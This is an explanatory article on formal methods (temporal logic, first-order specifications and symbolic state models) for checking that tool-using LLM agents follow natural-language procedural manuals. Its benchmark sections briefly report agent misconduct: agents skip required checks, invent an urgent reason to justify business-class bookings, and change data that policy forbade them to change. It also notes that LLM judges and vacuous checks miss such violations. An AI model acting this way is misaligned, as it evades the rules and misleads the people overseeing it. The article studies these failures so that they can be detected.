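# Formal methods for making tool-using LLM agents follow natural-language procedural manuals

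## Procedural manuals, tool calls and compliance

Companies, hospitals and airlines govern much of their routine work with procedural manuals, which are standing instructions, written in ordinary language, for how staff must carry out certain tasks. Agents built on large language models (LLMs) now do some of this work, such as booking travel, ordering equipment and handling customer requests, by calling software functions. The same manuals apply to them. Formal methods, originally developed to verify hardware and software, offer one way to make an agent follow such a manual. Engineers or another LLM translate the text into rules with an exact mathematical meaning, and a program compares the agent's actions with those rules. The comparison can help test an agent, block forbidden actions or train a better agent.

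### How a tool-using agent works

An LLM on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions such as `check_inventory` or `create_purchase_order` that other software runs on request. A tool schema lists the available functions and the names and types of their arguments.

The agent starts from a task in ordinary language. It writes a tool call, which names one function and fills in its arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and returns a result, which the agent reads before writing the next call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this loop in which the run ends when the agent issues a special call named `done`.

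A trace is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores the tool's name, arguments, result and position in the sequence for each step. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the tools and arguments, and fixes the facts of each test scenario in advance. A program can directly test a rule that begins "if the item turns out to be out of stock" only when the trace includes the inventory tool's reply. Neither format includes the reasoning that the model writes between calls.

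### Manuals and one-task instructions

A manual is written before anyone makes a request, and a given request activates only a few of its rules. Ordinary instructions can also be long, but they are specific to a task. Anand and colleagues' *MANTRA* cites an earlier benchmark with instructions of up to 15,630 words, in which nearly every clause applies to the one task the instruction accompanies. The longest manual in *MANTRA* covers airline cabin safety in 16,644 words and comes with 148 tools. Someone handling an unruly passenger needs only a page or two of it, and both the agent and whoever checks the agent have to find those pages.

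A manual can also overrule the request. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks an employee to dismiss someone today. Whether the employee may do so depends on a paragraph in a policy document that the email never mentions. The paper's 65 office tasks follow this pattern, with requests of about 50 words and handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. In several tasks, the correct last step is to file a hold and notify the right person without taking the requested action. An agent that is good at carrying out requests can do badly on these tasks because it does what the request asks.

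### A worked example: ordering a monitor

*MANTRA*'s running example is a manual for buying computer hardware. In its core procedure, the agent must first check the inventory. If the item is in stock, the agent must assign a warehouse picker, the worker who fetches it from the shelf. If it is not in stock, the agent must consult the legacy portal, which lists refurbished units, before creating a purchase order. The full manual adds conditions about lead times and waiting periods.

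Suppose that Maya Torres has asked for one Dell monitor and that the warehouse has it. Three possible runs look like this:

| Run | Tool calls, in order | State at the end | Complies with the manual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct procedure | `check_inventory` (reply: in stock), `assign_warehouse_picker` | Picker assigned, nothing ordered | Yes |
| Skipped check | `assign_warehouse_picker` | Picker assigned, nothing ordered | No: nobody checked the inventory |
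| Needless purchase | `check_inventory` (reply: in stock), `create_purchase_order` | Purchase order created | No: the item was in stock |

In the run where the agent skipped the stock check, Maya still gets her monitor and the database looks as it should, because the agent guessed correctly that the monitor was in stock. Had it been out of stock, the same behaviour would have sent a picker to an empty shelf.

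### Judging by the final state

Many agent benchmarks compare the database at the end of a run with a correct version prepared in advance. This comparison is easy to run and repeatable, and it detects needless purchases. However, it cannot distinguish a run that skipped a required check from one that followed the procedure, because looking something up doesn't change the database.

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, use the term "near-miss" for a run that bypasses a required check and still ends correctly. Near-misses are not rare, but estimates of their frequency depend heavily on what is counted. On an airline customer-service benchmark, Rabinovich and colleagues found that 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data were hidden violations of this kind. *PolicyGuide* (2026) gives 25.4% for a plain agent on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks, counting data-changing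 calls in successful runs that lacked a required earlier lookup. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, broke at least one procedural rule despite a perfect score. This last result is probably less serious than it sounds, because a very common violation in the same model's runs was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which broke the benchmark's protocol but need not have harmed anyone.

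Final-state scoring can also fail a good run, since the prepared answer may be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that made all five expected calls, left the database in the right state and told the customer the correct total, $708. The official evaluator failed it for not mentioning the number 1628. Outside a benchmark, there is usually no prepared answer to compare against.

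### Judging with another LLM

Deployed services therefore often use a second LLM to judge the record of a run. An LLM judge can process prose, including what the agent told the customer, and doesn't need a prepared answer to compare against. In the monitor example, it could detect the missing inventory check if it is given the tool calls and the manual.

LLM judges can miss policy violations. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) scored 2,160 airline and retail runs in several ways and had two people label 120 of them. In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent had changed data when the policy required it to refuse. A judge based on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, passed all 11 in the main experiment, with or without the policy document in its prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the comparison, passed 6 of the 11 without the policy. With the policy,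 it failed all 11, but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the human labellers considered fully correct.

A judge can err in either direction. *PROBE* (2026) describes one that flagged 77% of instances as violations, while human annotators flagged 20%. The policy's wording also affects verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewriting a policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, not counting the judges' ordinary fluctuation.

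A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it sees and what it has to look for. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted errors in correct customer-service runs, for instance a refund of the right amount without the required eligibility check. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the final reply could not distinguish these faulty runs from the originals when the reply was the same in both. Told to check each step of the full record, the same model flagged all 200 such faults and none of 100 clean runs. This result is strong, but the runs were short and scripted, and each faulty run had only one planted error. An 8-billion-parameter model with the same instructions also flagged every clean run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which covers coding agents, reports that judges agreed well with people on local questions, such as whether the agent read a file, but had trouble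 when they had to follow all of the agent's actions through a long log.

### Judging by checks on the trace

The remaining approach, on which formal methods build, applies checks to the trace. A check is a condition that a program can test, such as "a call to `check_inventory` comes before any call to `assign_warehouse_picker`". The program needs no LLM and always gives the same trace the same verdict. Both faulty monitor runs fail under this approach.

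Even a crude check can be useful. Im tried one that compares only whether the task called for a change to the data and whether a change occurred. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but only 24 of the 53 runs in which labellers found that the agent's decision to change data, or not to, was wrong. Most of the 29 runs it missed involved changes that the task did call for but that had the wrong content or came at the wrong time, which the check did not examine.

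A richer set of checks narrows this gap but does not close it. Mohammadi's eight hand-written rules caught every instance of four types of planted fault but missed every instance of two others. One of the missed types was an invented promise in the reply to the customer, which no rule examined. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) note more generally in *Beyond Task Completion* that a log of tool calls does not show whether the agent described the policy or the data truthfully. Some rules cannot be turned into useful checks of this kind. For example, the cabin-safety manual in *MANTRA* advises against telling passengers about a bomb threat. Forbidding all announcements would be too broad, and forbidding a particular sentence would be useless because the agent could phrase the news differently. Some systems therefore combine fixed rules with an LLM judge. *CXBench* (2026), for example, passes a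 run only if both pass it.

All three approaches face the difficulty that people do not always agree on what a manual requires. Im's two annotators, reading the same policy, at first agreed on compliance in 65% of runs, and in 74% after meeting to align their criteria. The criterion they settled on also counted a run as compliant if its final state complied, so a run could pass despite some of the lapses that trace checks are meant to find. Whoever translates a manual into checks has to settle such questions before the agent runs.

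### Four kinds of rule

Most of a manual's rules about tool calls fall into four kinds. A prohibition forbids an action, such as creating a purchase order when the monitor is in stock. An ordering rule requires one event to come before another, as with the inventory check and the picker.

An argument rule limits the values an agent can pass in a tool call. In the example travel manual in *MENTOR*, an agent may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. The agent uses the same booking tool for either class, and only the value of one argument makes the call a violation. Anand and colleagues saw agents get round this rule by making up an urgent reason, so a check has to determine whether anything earlier in the run supports the value.

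The fourth kind is the obligation, which requires something to happen before the task ends. Without obligations, an agent could comply by doing nothing. It would create no forbidden order and assign no picker too early, but Maya would not get a monitor. For a similar reason, Panavas and colleagues grade both required and forbidden results. Of their 824 criteria, 592 require a result and 232 forbid one.

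Obligations also differ in when a program can declare them broken. Creating a forbidden purchase order is an immediate violation. But an agent that has not yet assigned a required picker may still do so on its next call, and, as Elkoussy and Perez note, such a rule cannot be declared broken until the run ends. Blocking bad calls one at a time therefore cannot by itself make an agent finish its work.

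### Scores over repeated runs

LLM agents behave differently from run to run, so researchers repeat each task and report several success rates. For a task with *n* runs, of which *c* succeed, the usual estimates are

$$\text{Pass@1}=\frac{c}{n},\qquad \text{Pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{Pass}^{k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

each averaged over all tasks. The symbol $\binom{a}{b}$ stands for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@5 estimates the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, and Pass^5 (the same quantity as Pass<sup>5</sup>) the chance that all five do.

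If an agent completes a task in four of five runs, its Pass@1 on that task is 4/5, or 80%. Its Pass@5 is 100% because at least one run succeeded, and its Pass^5 is 0% because not all of them did. With exactly five runs per task, Pass^5 over a benchmark is the share of tasks that the agent completed in every run.

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced this stricter measure for work such as customer service, where an agent that succeeds only once in five attempts fails four customers. The measure gives a coarse estimate for a single task. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass all five about 33% of the time, but five runs can only give an estimate of 0% or 100%. The average over many tasks is more informative. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) objects that many papers report only Pass@1, often from a single run.

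### What "guarantee" means here

A formal method describes a system in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, then establishes facts about it by proof or exhaustive search. Testing an agent on a hundred tasks covers only those tasks, while a proof can cover every trace that fits the description, including those nobody thought to try. The guarantee that no passing trace breaks the manual depends on the formal rules expressing the manual and the tools behaving as the description assumes.

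Either condition can fail. On the first, Anand and colleagues write that agreement between their translated rules and a set of test traces is some evidence of a faithful translation, but not proof that the rules capture every requirement. The search in *MANTRA* also has a length limit, 16 calls in the experiments, so it can miss an inconsistency that appears only in longer traces.

Tools are the other weak point. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) distinguishes tools that enforce a policy themselves from tools that do not. An airline's cancellation function may check only that the reservation exists, and then cancel a ticket that cannot be cancelled under the policy, without returning an error. A proof that assumes every successful call was permitted can therefore reach a false conclusion. Tools can also return outdated information. In the monitor example, if the inventory database is a day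 out of date, `check_inventory` can report that a monitor is in stock when someone took it home yesterday. The agent then assigns a picker to collect the missing monitor, and every check on the trace still passes.

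## Writing a procedure as checks on tool calls

Researchers write checks on tool calls in formal languages that differ in what they can express about the order of calls, the item or customer a rule concerns, and the values inside a call. Small differences in the languages' definitions also change which runs pass the checks.

### A small grammar for a single task

In *MANTRA*, Anand and colleagues write checks with seven constructs. The two basic ones concern single calls. `call(t, a)` passes if the trace contains a call to tool *t* with arguments *a*, and `no_call(t, a)` passes if it contains none. Any argument left out of a check may take any value. So `no_call(create_purchase_order, {})` forbids every purchase order, while naming an item inside the braces would forbid only orders for that item. `or` joins two checks when a manual accepts either call.

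The remaining four constructs compare the position of a call with that of another call, the anchor:

| Check | Passes if |
|---|---|
| `after(A, anchor)` | every call matching A has an anchor call somewhere before it |
| `before(A, anchor)` | every call matching A has an anchor call somewhere after it |
| `follows(A, anchor)` | both calls occur, and some A comes after some anchor |
| `precedes(A, anchor)` | both calls occur, and some A comes before some anchor |

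Combined with `no_call`, the first two forbid matching calls after or before the anchor.

For Maya Torres's monitor, which is in stock, the checks could be:

```
call(check_inventory, {item: "Dell UltraSharp U2723QE"})
precedes(check_inventory, assign_warehouse_picker)
no_call(create_purchase_order, {})
```

The manual requires the agent to check the inventory before assigning a picker. To catch a skipped check, the author has to attach the condition to the picker assignment, with `after(assign_warehouse_picker, check_inventory)`. Writing the rule as `before(check_inventory, assign_warehouse_picker)` would pass the run in which the agent skipped the inventory check, because that run has no call to `check_inventory` that could be in the wrong place. Logicians call such a condition vacuously true.

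This version also passes vacuously if the agent never assigns a picker. That is correct for a prerequisite, since the manual does not require a picker for every request, but not for Maya's task, where somebody has to fetch the monitor. `precedes` and `follows` check the order of two calls and also require that both occur.

However, `precedes` has a gap of its own. For traces of at most *h* calls, Anand and colleagues translate the check above into

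$$\bigvee_{0\le i<j<h}\bigl(t_i=\texttt{check\_inventory}\ \wedge\ t_j=\texttt{assign\_warehouse\_picker}\bigr),$$

where $t_i$ is the tool called at step *i*. The large symbol means "or", so one correctly ordered pair is enough. An agent that assigns a picker, then checks the inventory, then assigns a picker again will pass, although its first assignment broke the manual. `after` rejects this run because it applies to every assignment. An author who wants both the obligation and the prohibition needs both checks.

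The grammar has no "if" construct and doesn't need one, because each *MANTRA* task fixes its facts in advance. A task in which the monitor is out of stock would have a different list, with `precedes(check_legacy_portal, create_purchase_order)` and a ban on assigning a picker. This works well for tests, but a company checking unanticipated requests needs the condition written into the rule.

### Linear temporal logic

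Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such general rules. Amir Pnueli's 1977 paper *The Temporal Logic of Programs* proposed it for reasoning about programs. Thirty years later, Maja Pesic, Helen Schonenberg and Wil van der Aalst applied it to business-process management in DECLARE, a framework that describes a workflow by the constraints every run must satisfy and leaves the exact sequence of steps open. Elkoussy and Perez name DECLARE as the direct motivation for the language of *AgentLTL*.

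LTL originally described infinite runs. This suits operating systems, which are meant to run indefinitely, but an agent's task ends. In 2013, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi set out a version for finite traces. Anand and colleagues use this version in *MENTOR*, adding one operator that refers to earlier points in the trace.

The logic starts from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each event of a trace. In the formulas below, *check* is true at an event if the event is a call to `check_inventory`. Similarly, *assign* stands for assigning a picker, *order* for creating a purchase order and *portal* for consulting the legacy portal. A trace has *n* events, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1. With $\varphi$ and $\psi$ standing for any formulas and *p* for a proposition, the operators are:

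| Formula | Name | True at event *i* if |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ | next | event *i* + 1 exists and $\varphi$ is true there |
| $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ | until | $\psi$ is true at some event *j* ≥ *i*, and $\varphi$ is true at every event from *i* to *j* − 1 |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ is true at event *i* or a later one |
| $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ is true at event *i* and every later one |
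| $\varphi\,\mathbf{W}\,\psi$ | weak until | $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ is true, or $\varphi$ is true from event *i* to the end |
| $\mathbf{O}\,p$ | once | *p* is true at event *i* or an earlier one |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at event 0. Formulas can also use the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then).

A "next" formula is false at the last event of a trace because no event follows it. The formula $\mathbf{G}(\textit{check}\to\mathbf{X}\,\textit{assign})$ requires the agent to assign a picker immediately after every inventory check, so any run that ends with a check violates it.

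There are two common ways to write a prerequisite:

$$(\neg\textit{assign})\ \mathbf{W}\ \textit{check}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{G}(\textit{assign}\to\mathbf{O}\,\textit{check}).$$

The formula with weak until forbids assigning pickers until the first inventory check. The one with the past operator requires every assignment to come after an inventory check. The two formulas accept the same traces. If the first check is at event *j*, both forbid assignments before *j* and allow them afterwards, and if there is no check, both forbid all assignments. The past operator also counts the current event, but this makes no difference here because a single call cannot be both a check and an assignment. Anand and colleagues note that the past operator adds no expressive power to LTL. Its advantage is that an author can write a prerequisite directly.

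Ordinary until would be a mistake here because $(\neg\textit{assign})\,\mathbf{U}\,\textit{check}$ also requires an inventory check to take place. The formula would therefore fail an agent that correctly handled a request unrelated to hardware.

The core of the procurement manual can now be written once for all hardware requests:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}\bigl((\textit{assign}\vee\textit{order})\to\mathbf{O}\,\textit{check}\bigr)\\
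&\mathbf{G}(\textit{in\_stock}\to\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{order})\\
&\mathbf{G}(\textit{order}\to\mathbf{O}\,\textit{portal})\\
&\mathbf{F}(\textit{assign\_ok}\vee\textit{order\_ok})
\end{aligned}$$

The proposition *in_stock* is true at an inventory check that shows the item is available. The ban on ordering stocked items therefore takes effect only after the agent has checked the inventory. Without the formula on the first line, an agent could avoid the ban by never checking.

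The last line is the obligation. The ending "ok" means that the tool's reply confirmed success, so a failed attempt to assign a picker does not count. Anand and colleagues point out that a failed call does not by itself release the agent from the obligation. If the manual includes an exception, such as when a manager cancels the request, the author has to add it to the formula as an alternative.

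*AgentLTL* uses the same future operators as *MENTOR*, plus one called release, but most of its basic statements work differently. Elkoussy and Perez define `Called(t)` as true if tool *t* appears anywhere in the trace, whichever event is being evaluated. As a result, some formulas that seem to express order don't. With `Called` for both tools, "always, if search then eventually cite" accepts a run that cites first and searches afterwards, because both statements are true at every event. An author has to use special predicates to express order. `InOrder` checks whether the listed tools appear in sequence anywhere in the trace, and `Before` compares the first occurrence of one tool with the first occurrence of another. `Before` fails if either tool is missing, unlike the construct of the same name in *MANTRA*.

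The differences show up on short traces:

| Calls in the trace | $\mathbf{G}(\textit{assign}\to\mathbf{O}\,\textit{check})$, or *MANTRA*'s `after` | *MANTRA*'s `precedes`, or *AgentLTL*'s `InOrder` | *AgentLTL*'s `Before` |
|---|---|---|---|
| check, assign | pass | pass | pass |
| assign | fail | fail | fail |
| neither call | pass | fail | fail |
| assign, check, assign | fail | pass | fail |
| check monitor, assign monitor, assign keyboard | pass | pass | pass |

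Every version accepts the last run, in which nobody checked whether the keyboard was in stock.

### Binding a rule to an item or a customer

The keyboard run passes because *check* and *assign* do not specify an item. The same gap affects any manual that handles more than one thing, such as two reservations, two patients or two routes. It can also block actions the manual allows. The travel manual in *MENTOR* forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 km. If the formulas ignored the route, one short trip would rule out flights for the rest of the task.

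Anand and colleagues therefore give propositions parameters. The travel manual also requires a distance check before any booking, and the rule for a trip from *x* to *y* is

$$\neg\bigl(\textit{booked\_train}(x,y)\vee\textit{booked\_flight}(x,y)\bigr)\ \mathbf{W}\ \textit{checked\_distance}(x,y).$$

The software checks this formula separately for each route that comes up, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The author also writes a rule for finding the entity (the route, order or customer in question) in a call's arguments or result. If a lookup returns five reservations, the software can treat each one as an entity.

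A parameter in a proposition's name limits the proposition to calls about that entity only if the author also writes the comparison between the parameter and the call's arguments. Without that comparison, a call about one route counts for every route. The software compares entities as text, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, so it treats "DELL monitor" and "Dell monitor" as the same item but "Dell display" as a different one.

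Elkoussy and Perez instead use quantifiers over values found in the trace. A function *D* extracts a list, for instance all items that the inventory tool reported as out of stock. The rule that the agent must look each of them up in the portal becomes

$$\forall x\in D.\ \texttt{CalledWith}(\texttt{check\_legacy\_portal},\{\texttt{item}: x\}).$$

The program computes the list, substitutes each value for *x*, and tests each resulting statement. If the list is empty, the rule passes. An agent that never checks the inventory produces an empty list, so a second rule must require the check. *MENTOR* reduces this problem for obligations by having a separate LLM turn the user's request into an initial event, so the requested trip creates a duty before the agent calls any tool.

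He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, work with the calls themselves. Their specifications are formulas in first-order logic about calls *c* and *c′*, where $c'\prec c$ means that *c′* came earlier and $c'.r$ is the result of *c′*. In this style, the picker rule would be

$$\forall c:\textit{assign}.\ \exists c':\textit{check}.\quad c'\prec c\ \wedge\ c'.\textit{item}=c.\textit{item}\ \wedge\ c'.r=\text{in stock}.$$

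For every assignment, there must be an earlier inventory check of the same item that found it in stock. This formula is longer than the LTL version, but it covers order, item and result together, and it rejects the keyboard run. The paper's own example has the same form. It allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after a check has confirmed that the passenger has not flown any part of it.

### Limits on argument values

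Propositions are also awkward for numbers and free text. A manual might cap a refund or restrict a booking class, and an author cannot list a separate proposition for every amount or string an agent could write.

*MENTOR* handles these rules with a second kind of condition. An argument constraint attaches to a proposition, and whenever a proposed call makes that proposition true, the call's arguments must satisfy the constraint. The constraint can refer to earlier calls and their results, but not to the result of the proposed call, which does not exist yet. For a flight from *x* to *y*, the rule on business class is

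$$a[\text{origin}]=x\ \wedge\ a[\text{destination}]=y\ \wedge\ \bigl(a[\text{class}]\neq\text{business}\ \vee\ B_{x,y}\bigr).$$

Here *a* stands for the call's arguments. $B_{x,y}$ is true only if the history contains both an urgent reason and evidence that no economy seat is left. If a user asks for business class from Toronto to Chicago without giving an urgent reason, $B_{x,y}$ is false. The last bracket then reduces to "the class is not business", so an economy booking passes and a business booking fails.

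A program can reach that verdict just by putting in the values and evaluating the expression. Anand and colleagues also translate the constraint for an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. The solver can then propose arguments the manual would allow, which a guard can pass on to the agent.

Constraints can refer to the latest matching call, the number of matching calls or all the values that earlier lookups returned. For example, a rule can require that an identifier in a call was returned by an earlier lookup. If the lookup never happened, its fields are empty and the expression does not automatically fail, so an author who wants to require the lookup has to write a separate condition.

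Some evidence suggests that ignoring arguments matters in practice. Anand and colleagues examined the patient-intake tasks in SOP-Bench, a benchmark based on industrial procedures. In these tasks, the agent must look up facts such as a patient's insurance status and pass them to a registration tool. The benchmark's version of that tool ignored its inputs and returned the stored correct answer, and the scorer checked only the tools' outputs. Among runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 68% of those by Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, and 48% of those by the older Llama 3.1 8B registered a patient with values that did not match the lookups. Both models are weak by current standards, so the rates may not carry over to newer ones, but the scorer would have accepted the same error from any agent.

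Checking arguments too literally causes the opposite problem. Anand and colleagues reviewed their automatically generated tasks and removed a few for faults such as checks that required one exact string.

### Where a value came from

The right refund amount might be the fare minus a fee, so it may not equal any number that a tool returned. A rule that compares the amount with earlier results would reject this legitimate calculation. It would also accept a number that the agent made up if it happened to be right.

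He and colleagues address this with a value-flow relation, written $\leadsto$, which means that one value depends on data from another. Their rule for airline refunds is

$$\forall c:\textit{refund}.\ \exists c':\textit{get\_reservation}.\quad c'.r\leadsto c.\textit{amount}\ \wedge\ c.\textit{reservation}=c'.\textit{reservation}.$$

Every refund amount must derive from a lookup of the reservation the agent is refunding. The verifier checks this with a provenance map, which records the tool results that contributed to each variable's current value. If a plan stores a reservation in one variable and uses it to compute a refund stored in another, the map links the refund to the lookup.

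This works because He and colleagues have the agent write a plan with explicit variables before it acts. An ordinary trace records that the agent passed 120 to the refund tool, but not how it got that number from the lookup, because that step happened inside the model. A checker given only the trace has to guess the connection from the values. The relation does not establish that the amount is correct, because an agent that refunds twice the fare has still derived the amount from the reservation.

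*AgentLTL* applies a related idea to what the agent tells the user. Its grounding rule is

$$\kappa_{\text{ground}}\ \equiv\ \forall e\in\text{ent}(a).\ e\in\text{out}(\tau).$$

In this formula, *a* is the final answer, $\text{ent}(a)$ is the set of entities it mentions, and $\text{out}(\tau)$ is the set of entities in the tool results of trace $\tau$. Every entity in the answer must have appeared in some tool result. Elkoussy and Perez try the rule on questions about where a function or class is defined in a software project. The entities are file paths, function signatures and other code names. A program finds them by pattern matching. A file counts only if the agent has opened it, not if it was just listed in a directory.

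A refusal such as "I don't know" passes the rule automatically because it contains no file path or function name to look for in the tool results. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge this problem. When they told Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, to answer only from files it had read and otherwise to refuse, 91.7% of the answers that passed the rule were refusals. Their program does fail an agent that never opens a file, so an agent can't pass by refusing without looking. Requiring every answer to name a file would stop refusals from passing, but it would also fail honest refusals when the agent cannot find the answer, so it seems better to count refusals separately.

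A grounded answer can also be wrong. If an agent opens the main file of a plotting library and names that file as the place where a function is defined, the answer passes the rule even when the function is defined elsewhere. The rule helps catch answers given from memory, but it cannot replace a correctness check.

### Turning verdicts into a score

In *MANTRA*, a run complies only if it passes every check. Elkoussy and Perez also want to distinguish a run with one lapse from a run that went wrong throughout, partly because a graded score is more useful for training. They give each constraint $\kappa_i$ a positive weight $w_i$. If *G* is the set of all constraints for a task and *V* the set that the trace violates, the compliance score is

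$$C=1-\frac{\sum_{i\in V}w_i}{\sum_{i\in G}w_i}.$$

The score is 1 if the trace violates nothing and 0 if it violates everything.

The formula does not determine the weights. Elkoussy and Perez avoid equal weights because a single arithmetic error early in a run can make many later arguments wrong, and the score would collapse even if the agent had followed the procedure. They sort constraints into six layers and give more weight to the structural ones:

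- order of the whole sequence: 4
- order of pairs of calls: 3
- number of calls: 3
- choice of branch: 2
- arguments taken directly from the prompt: 1.5
- exact arguments, including computed ones: 1

Applied to Maya's monitor, these weights might give the following constraints:

| Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent assigns a picker and creates no purchase order (`BranchCalled`) | 2 |
| The agent checks the inventory for the monitor (`CalledWith`) | 1.5 |
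| The sequence check, assign appears in the trace (`InOrder`) | 4 |
| The first check comes before the first assignment (`Before`) | 3 |
| The number of purchase orders is zero (`CalledN`) | 3 |

The total weight is 13.5. An agent that assigns a picker without checking the inventory violates the constraints with weights 1.5, 4 and 3, so its score is 1 − 8.5/13.5, or about 0.37. Other runs score as follows:

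| Calls in the trace | Violated weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| check, assign | 0 | 1.00 |
| check, assign, order | 5 | 0.63 |
| assign | 8.5 | 0.37 |
| no calls | 10.5 | 0.22 |
| check, order | 12 | 0.11 |

The agent that follows the procedure but then buys an unneeded second monitor scores 0.63. The agent that skips the check scores 0.37, although Maya gets her monitor and the company loses nothing. A company that cares most about money would rank the second run higher. Raising the weight of the constraint on the number of purchase orders from 3 to 10 produces that ranking, with 0.41 for the unneeded purchase and 0.59 for the skipped check.

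Overlapping constraints have a similar effect. With only two tools, `InOrder` and `Before` test nearly the same thing, but together they make up more than half of the total weight. Dropping `Before` raises the score of the run that skipped the check from 0.37 to 0.48. Adding constraints that almost every run satisfies, even vacuously, also raises imperfect scores. Scores are therefore comparable only between runs graded with the same constraints and weights. A score of 0.9 does not mean that the agent did 90% of what the manual requires, and the agent may still have broken the most important rule.

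### What these languages leave out

LTL describes the order of events but not the time between them. The procurement manual has waiting periods, but a trace that numbers its calls 0, 1, 2 does not show whether a second or a day passed between them. *AgentLTL* has a predicate, `WithinSteps`, that limits the number of calls between two events, but Elkoussy and Perez list timing among the things their constraints do not cover. A partial solution is to have a tool return the elapsed time. In *SOTERIA*, an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the plan calls a tool that computes the hours since booking and compares the result with 24. This only works if such a tool exists and the agent has to call it.

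Like trace checks in general, checks on tool calls can verify little about messages to people. The grounding rule can compare the names in an answer with tool results, but it cannot be used to check whether an explanation is clear, polite or misleading. Anand and colleagues state that *MENTOR* cannot ensure that an agent's natural-language outputs are correct, and they do not consider it applicable to tasks that require interaction with people. Such tasks include much of customer service, where the agent has to ask for consent or explain a refusal.

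All the rules so far also apply to one trace at a time. Some requirements, which computer scientists call hyperproperties, compare several traces. For example, a company may want two customers in identical circumstances to receive the same refund. If the manual allows anything between $50 and $100, a run that pays $50 and a run that pays $100 both comply, and the unfairness is visible only when someone compares them. Another example is non-interference, which requires that one activity, such as work on a confidential file, has no effect on what another activity produces. Testing this requires knowing what the agent would have done had the file been different, which a single trace cannot show. Elkoussy and Perez note that their language cannot express such properties, and that they may matter when several agents work in parallel.

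## Modelling a procedure as states and transitions

Another way to formalize a manual is to build a symbolic model of its procedure. The model describes each situation that can arise using variables, such as whether a monitor is in stock and whether someone has assigned a picker. The values of all the variables at one moment make up a state, and a tool call is a transition from one state to the next.

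*MANTRA* uses a symbolic model alongside its checks. The checks depend on the facts of a single task, such as whether Maya Torres's monitor is in stock. The model covers a passage of the manual and leaves such facts unspecified. Anand and colleagues generated four tasks from each sampled passage and used the same model for all four.

The model specifies which calls the manual permits in each state, but it includes no goal, so an agent that makes no calls complies with it. The requirement to get Maya her monitor appears only in the checks. Because an LLM writes the model and the checks separately, Anand and colleagues can compare the two to find mistakes in either.

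### States, tools and transitions

Formally, a model consists of a set of possible states $\mathcal{X}$, the set of tools $\mathcal{T}$ that are relevant to the passage, and a relation $\delta_t(x,x',a)$ for each tool *t*. The relation holds if a call to *t* with arguments *a* can take the procedure from state *x* to state *x′*. The model permits a trace of $\ell$ calls if there are states $x_0,\dots,x_\ell$ such that

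$$\delta_{t_i}(x_i,x_{i+1},a_i)\quad\text{holds for every } i \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } \ell-1.$$

Some variables correspond to entries in the company's database, which the agent can look up with a tool. Others, such as whether a request is still pending, exist only within the task. No tool returns their values, so the prompt has to include them.

Listing every permitted pair of states would be impractical, since 20 yes-or-no variables already give more than a million states. Anand and colleagues instead describe each tool by its preconditions, which must hold before the call, and its postconditions, which hold after it. This style comes from automated planning, where the STRIPS planner used it in 1971 and PDDL, the standard input language for AI planners, still does. A PDDL problem also includes a goal, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains, and a planner searches for a sequence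 of actions that reaches it. In related work, He and colleagues treat an agent's whole plan as a transition system, and *MENTOR* uses a game graph to guide an agent during a run.

### The procurement manual as a model

In *MANTRA*'s modelling language, every expression stands in parentheses with its operator first, so `(= in_stock true)` means that the item is in stock. The word `next` refers to a variable's value after the call. Text after a semicolon is a comment. The core of the procurement manual needs five variables and four tools:

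```
(model
  (var in_stock          Bool)  ; does the warehouse have the item?
  (var inventory_checked Bool)  ; has the agent looked it up?
  (var legacy_checked    Bool)  ; has the agent consulted the portal?
  (var picker_assigned   Bool)  ; is a worker fetching the item?
  (var po_created        Bool)  ; does a purchase order exist?

  (transition check_inventory
    (params (item product))
    (pre)
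    (post (= (next inventory_checked) true)))

  (transition check_legacy_portal
    (params (item product))
    (pre)
    (post (= (next legacy_checked) true)))

  (transition assign_warehouse_picker
    (params (item product))
    (pre (= in_stock true)
         (= inventory_checked true))
    (post (= (next picker_assigned) true)))

  (transition create_purchase_order
    (params (item product))
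    (pre (= in_stock false)
         (= inventory_checked true)
         (= legacy_checked true))
    (post (= (next po_created) true))))
```

An agent can check the inventory or the portal at any time, because those tools have no preconditions. The other two tools have preconditions that encode the manual's rules about stock and earlier lookups.

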